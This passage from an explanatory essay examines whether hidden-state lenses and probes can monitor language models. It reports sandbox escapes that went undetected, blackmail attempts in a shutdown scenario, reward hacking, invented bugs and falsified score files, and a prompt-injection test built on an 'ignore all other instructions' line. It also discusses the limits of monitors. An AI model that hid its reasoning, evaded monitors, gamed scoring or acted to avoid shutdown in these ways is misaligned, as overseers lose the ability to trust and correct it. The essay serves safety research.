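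Stopping such an attempt early barely lowers accuracy, because continuing would almost never have led to the right answer. Starting again might have led to it, but a system that used this probe to decide when to start again would accept most of these failed attempts. No single probe located the fatal step more accurately than a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the reasoning alone.

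## Can these signals support monitoring?

A monitor checks what a model is doing so that people or software can step in when something goes wrong. A reading that always matches the output is ideal for early exit, but it would give a monitor almost no new information. Suppose an agent, a model that acts by calling software tools, is about to write the command "delete", and a lens already gives "delete" at layer 20 of 32. The warning comes 12 layers early, a small fraction of a second. The software that runs the agent's commands could instead read the finished command before executing it.

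These signals are more useful for monitoring when they reveal something the output doesn't. For example, the model may have recognised a trap without mentioning it, or given an ordinary-looking answer because of an instruction hidden in a web page. A change of answer partway through the layers might also indicate misleading material in the prompt, whose influence Wynn and colleagues try to avoid by using early exits.

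Some readings come many tokens before the output. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a user tells a Claude model about taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the J-lens gave "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, it gave "safely", "safe" and "maximum". The model had not yet written anything, so a monitoring system would have had time to act. Another program could have read the dose in the prompt, but the lens adds evidence that the model represented the danger internally.

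### Rare events and false alarms

A wrong early exit usually costs little, and exits happen all the time. The events that a monitor looks for are rare, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem. Let $b$ be the share of responses that are bad, $d$ the share of bad responses that the monitor detects, and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is then

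$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is bad, and the monitor detects 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 100,000 responses it flags 95 bad ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

A high AUC can hide this problem. Suppose a detector ranks 1% of harmless responses above all the bad ones and the other 99% below them. Its AUC is 0.99, but any threshold that catches a bad response also flags that 1%. If 1 response in 1,000 is bad, at most about 9% of the alarms are correct.

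False alarms also add up when a monitor checks every token. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, 63% of harmless 1,000-token responses will set off at least one.

A second check that takes more time or compute can make a noisy monitor usable. If it keeps 90% of the 95 correct alarms and only 1% of the 4,995 false ones, about 86 bad responses and 50 harmless ones remain flagged. This works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

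### More reasoning goes unwritten

Developers can already monitor models that reason in text fairly well by having another model read the reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that this works better than looking only at a model's actions, and that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. A lens is worth adding only if it reveals something a reader of the text would miss.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. According to its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

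A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the results. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

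In another test, models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

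*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, are also better at reasoning without writing their reasoning down. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what appears in its written reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, because a model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may still write out its steps.

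draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence on perplexity and cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. If that is right, the models that do the most unwritten reasoning may also be hard to read with a J-lens, given its failures in Ouro and Huginn.

### Detecting injected instructions

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested whether a prediction's path through the layers could expose a prompt injection, an attack that slips new instructions into a model's input. They had Pythia-12B answer multiple-choice questions from nine datasets. They made an attacked version of each prompt by adding an instruction to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

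The researchers used the tuned lens to record the log-probability of each answer option at every layer, then gave these trajectories to two standard outlier detectors. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags points that take few splits to separate from the rest. The local outlier factor flags points in sparser regions than their neighbours. They trained both detectors only on normal prompts, which makes the test more realistic because nobody can train a monitor on attacks that don't exist yet.

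The comparison method used no lens. It was a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a hidden state $h$ lies from the normal ones, allowing for how much each direction usually varies:

$$D(h)^2 = (h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the normal states and $\Sigma$ is their covariance. The method reads a single layer in the middle of the model. The table gives each detector's AUC; guessing would score 0.5.

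| Dataset | Tuned lens, isolation forest | Tuned lens, local outlier factor | Distance at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| MC-TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| BoolQ, MNLI, QNLI, QQP, SST-2 | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The trajectories were clearly better on only one dataset, ARC-Challenge. On SciQ, even the logit lens did better than the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the distance with the trajectories, since the distance uses every coordinate of one layer's state, while a trajectory uses a few numbers from every layer.

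They also observe that detection was nearly perfect where the attack pushed accuracy far below chance. On BoolQ, for example, accuracy fell from 67.1% to zero. The other results fit this pattern less well. On SST-2, accuracy fell only to 49.1%, about chance with two possible answers, yet detection was still perfect. On MC-TACO, the attack cut the model's score from 0.40 to 0.06, but the tuned-lens detectors reached only 0.68 and 0.74.

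It is also unclear whether the detectors responded to the attack itself or to any unfamiliar addition. Every attacked prompt contained the extra message and no normal prompt contained an extra message, so a detector that reacted to any unfamiliar addition would have done just as well. Adding harmless messages, such as "Please answer carefully", to some of the normal prompts would test this. Prompts vary far more in ordinary use than in a benchmark, so unusual but harmless prompts would probably cause most of the false alarms in ordinary use.

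### Concepts that never reach the text

Unlike an outlier detector, which can only flag a prompt, the J-lens produces words that can suggest a reason. Anthropic's researchers have tried it in their safety audits. In one audit, a program playing the user invited Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it liked. The model looked up interpretability research, and the program returned fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Over the text of those results, the J-lens produced "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". The model's reply didn't mention the results and described invented research progress instead. Readers couldn't have known from the reply that the model had recognised the results as fake.

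A second audit used a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the readings included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". To check whether the model behaved well because it had recognised a test, the researchers erased the J-lens directions for 28 tokens, such as "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation", from the middle band of layers and ran the scenario again.

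The model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Recognising the test was therefore part of the reason for its good behaviour, although it still declined to blackmail in most runs on ethical grounds. The 28 tokens also included "fake", "sham" and the word fragment "fals", so the change may have made the model less able to doubt anything it read.

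This case mainly shows how a live monitor could raise false alarms. "Leverage" and "threatening" appeared in the readings, yet the unaltered model didn't attempt blackmail in any of the 180 runs. A monitor that flagged these words as a sign of coming blackmail would have been wrong every time, even if the words correctly indicated that the model had recognized the opportunity.

Sometimes the readings accompanied real misconduct. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan and "fake" at the verb "add". The model had not yet written any such word, but it may have been about to, and the same confound affects probes for a final answer. In another case, the lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed false results into a score file. A monitor that reads actions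 could have caught that edit, so the reading mainly adds evidence of intent.

Even evidence of intent can mislead. In one case, the model silently replaced a tool's wrong output, but the word "hiding" had appeared in the readout before the tool returned anything. The researchers attribute this to the instructions, which described tool calls as private.

"Fake" referred to the search results in the first audit, to the whole situation in the second and to the model's own invention in the third. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-lens lists concepts without showing how they are related. A monitor that flags "fake" therefore can't distinguish a model that has noticed a deception from one that is committing it. The lens also can identify only concepts that fit in one token, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its readings. If a model has practised a misbehaviour until it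 is automatic, the readings might show no sign of it.

A more systematic test supports the idea that readings can reveal what the text leaves out. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare or lower food prices. They then forced it to begin a reply with the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for that option. Right after the forced choice, however, "BUT" was prominent in the readings. It was much more prominent than when the researchers forced the preferred option or a factual mistake, and more prominent than in the same model before it became an assistant. The model's written arguments showed no sign of an objection, though whether "BUT" amounts to one is a matter of interpretation.

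These readings suit an audit better than a live monitor. Auditors choose suspicious cases, where bad behaviour is more common, and they can examine each reading by hand and use slower methods. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another copy to rebuild the state from the description. In the audit of Opus 4.6, this method also revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A full description can express relations that a list of words can't, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that such methods need much more compute and can produce details that are not in the state.

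### Signs of trained-in misbehaviour

The audits' best controls involve two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The first learned reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Researchers trained it on made-up documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. Later safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent.

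Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding prompts to the model at each of these three stages and to a clean version. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" were among the J-lens's top ten at the start of each reply. When they forced the reply to begin with "I", the words were common at all three stages and almost absent from the clean version. The words were less common over the first 20 tokens that the models wrote freely, which is closer to normal use. They also appeared when the model had only read the documents and had not yet practised cheating. The readings may therefore reflect what the model had read about as well as what it was disposed to do.

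The second model had learned that the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. It catered to these biases and hid this from users. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the top 25 words, even on prompts unrelated to the biases. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a version without the hidden aim. When the logit lens was used on the misbehaving model, neither word appeared.

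An auditor of a new model would not know which words to look for, as the researchers did. If the auditor lists the top 25 words at 50 layers for each of 1,000 tokens, the lists will have 1.25 million entries, and a few will look suspicious for innocent reasons. Comparing the model with an earlier version of itself narrows the search, as long as the lens fits both versions equally well.

If examples of the misbehaviour are available, a probe can be trained on them, and no list of words is needed. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking. The company says its probes are efficient enough to detect reward hacking in real time.

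### Predicting an agent's tool calls

Agents also fail in less dramatic ways, such as answering from memory when they should have looked something up. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes to predict, just before each step, whether the task required a tool and whether the next tool call was of low, medium or high risk. They averaged the hidden states of the last 32 tokens in GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B and passed the averages through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The probes used these features as input. They also trained probes directly on the hidden states.

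The table adds a simple baseline that we calculated from their data, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

| Accuracy on held-out steps (%) | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed: most common answer | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Tool needed: probe on features | 75.3 | 71.4 |
| Tool needed: probe on hidden states | 81.8 | 81.0 |
| Risk: always "low" | 88.8 | 86.7 |
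| Risk: probe on features | 90.3 | 88.5 |
| Risk: probe on hidden states | 94.0 | 96.3 |

The risk probes on features look accurate mostly because nearly nine in ten calls were low-risk. The probes on hidden states did better in every comparison. Tatsat and Shater still prefer the features because a reviewer can see which ones caused an alarm, such as one related to passwords.

For GPT-OSS-20B, the feature probe flagged 49 of 69 high-risk calls and wrongly flagged 20 of the 918 others, so 71% of its alarms were correct. If only one call in 1,000 were high-risk, about 3% of its alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

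A simpler check might replace the risk probe. Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels using keywords that describe each tool, so sending an email or running code counts as high risk. Software could apply the same rule to the finished tool call before running it.

The probe for whether a tool is needed is more useful, because a monitor can't inspect a call that was never made. On 760 held-out tasks, GPT-OSS-20B failed to call a tool at 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these omissions. We estimate from the published error rates that a little over half of its alarms about missing calls would be correct. This share is much higher than in the base-rate example only because omissions were so common.

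The probe's training labels recorded what the task required, regardless of what the model went on to do. The probe flagged omitted calls about as often as it recognised the need for a tool in general (74%). It may therefore be inferring from the context that a tool is needed rather than detecting the model's decision, in which case a separate model given the prompt could do the same job. Tatsat and Shater also didn't compare the probe with the probability that the model assigns to starting a tool call, which is available without extra computation.

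They then applied the probes to a second benchmark, BFCL, without retraining. The tool-need probe gave the right answer at 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS-20B and 77.7% for Gemma. But most of these steps required a tool. Gemma's own calls were right at 87.6% of steps, although it missed only 0.2% of the calls it needed and made unnecessary calls at 98.5% of the other steps. If $p$ is the share of steps that required a tool, then

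$$0.998\,p + 0.015\,(1-p) = 0.876,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.88$. A monitor that always answered "tool needed" would have matched the probe on one model and beaten it on the other. The risk probes did worse still. In one stock-trading task, the probe for GPT-OSS-20B rated all five steps as high risk, including one that only looked up account information.

### Do late-settling answers tend to be wrong?

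A monitor could also use the layer at which an answer settles as a warning that the answer may be wrong. Belrose and colleagues tested a related idea, that answers to questions a model takes longer to learn settle at later layers. They used the tuned lens to find the layer at which each of Pythia-12B's answers settled, and 143 saved checkpoints to find when in training its answer to each question stopped changing. The two were positively correlated on all 11 datasets for which they give results, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, the correlation was negative on two datasets, so the result depends on the lens.

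The saturation layer therefore carries some information about difficulty, but this doesn't mean it can detect errors, because an answer can become fixed during training without being correct. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, the correlation was 0.50 even though the model was right only 21.4% of the time, no better than guessing.

The obvious baseline for detecting errors is the model's confidence in its final answer. The saturation layer is known only after the model has finished, when that confidence is also available. Hard questions probably lower confidence and also make the answer settle at a later layer, so a correlation between saturation layer and difficulty can't show that the layer adds information beyond confidence. A better test would compare answers given with equal confidence. If those that settled at layer 30 were wrong more often than those that settled at layer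 10, the path through the layers would be worth monitoring. Monitoring might be most useful where late layers suppress a right answer, but it is not known how often that happens in ordinary use.

### Cost, access and new models

The amount of computation a monitor needs depends on how much of the vocabulary it scores. By Kaplan's estimate for a model with 7 billion parameters, scoring the whole vocabulary after every layer would take more than twice as much computation as running the layers. A monitor for a fixed list of 28 words can compute their directions in advance and compare each state with only those, which takes almost no computation. But it can't determine whether a word ranks among the top ten, because it has no scores for the other words. Trained probes take similarly little computation to run.

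Early exit can also remove the signal a monitor needs. Of the 20 features that mattered most to the tool-need probe for GPT-OSS-20B, 13 came from layer 23, the highest layer that Tatsat and Shater read. If the model exits before that layer, it never computes the state that contains them.

All these methods require access to the hidden states. A company that uses a model through an online service usually receives only its output. The developer can run such a monitor, and so can anyone who runs an open model on their own computers, but most customers and outside inspectors would need the developer's cooperation.

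A monitor built for one model may not work on another. For GPT-OSS-20B, removing ten features from the probe's input reversed four of ten decisions, while for Gemma, removing 200 reversed only one of ten. Tatsat and Shater warn that the features may change between versions of a model, and that a new set of tools requires new thresholds. The tuned lens transferred well from LLaMA to the chat model Vicuna, but for a monitor, both the readings and the false-alarm rate need to carry over.

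Training can also remove the evidence that monitoring relies on. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites findings that models penalised for bad reasoning kept exploiting their scoring while writing reasoning that looked harmless. Hidden-state readings may weaken in a similar way if training rewards models for hiding them.
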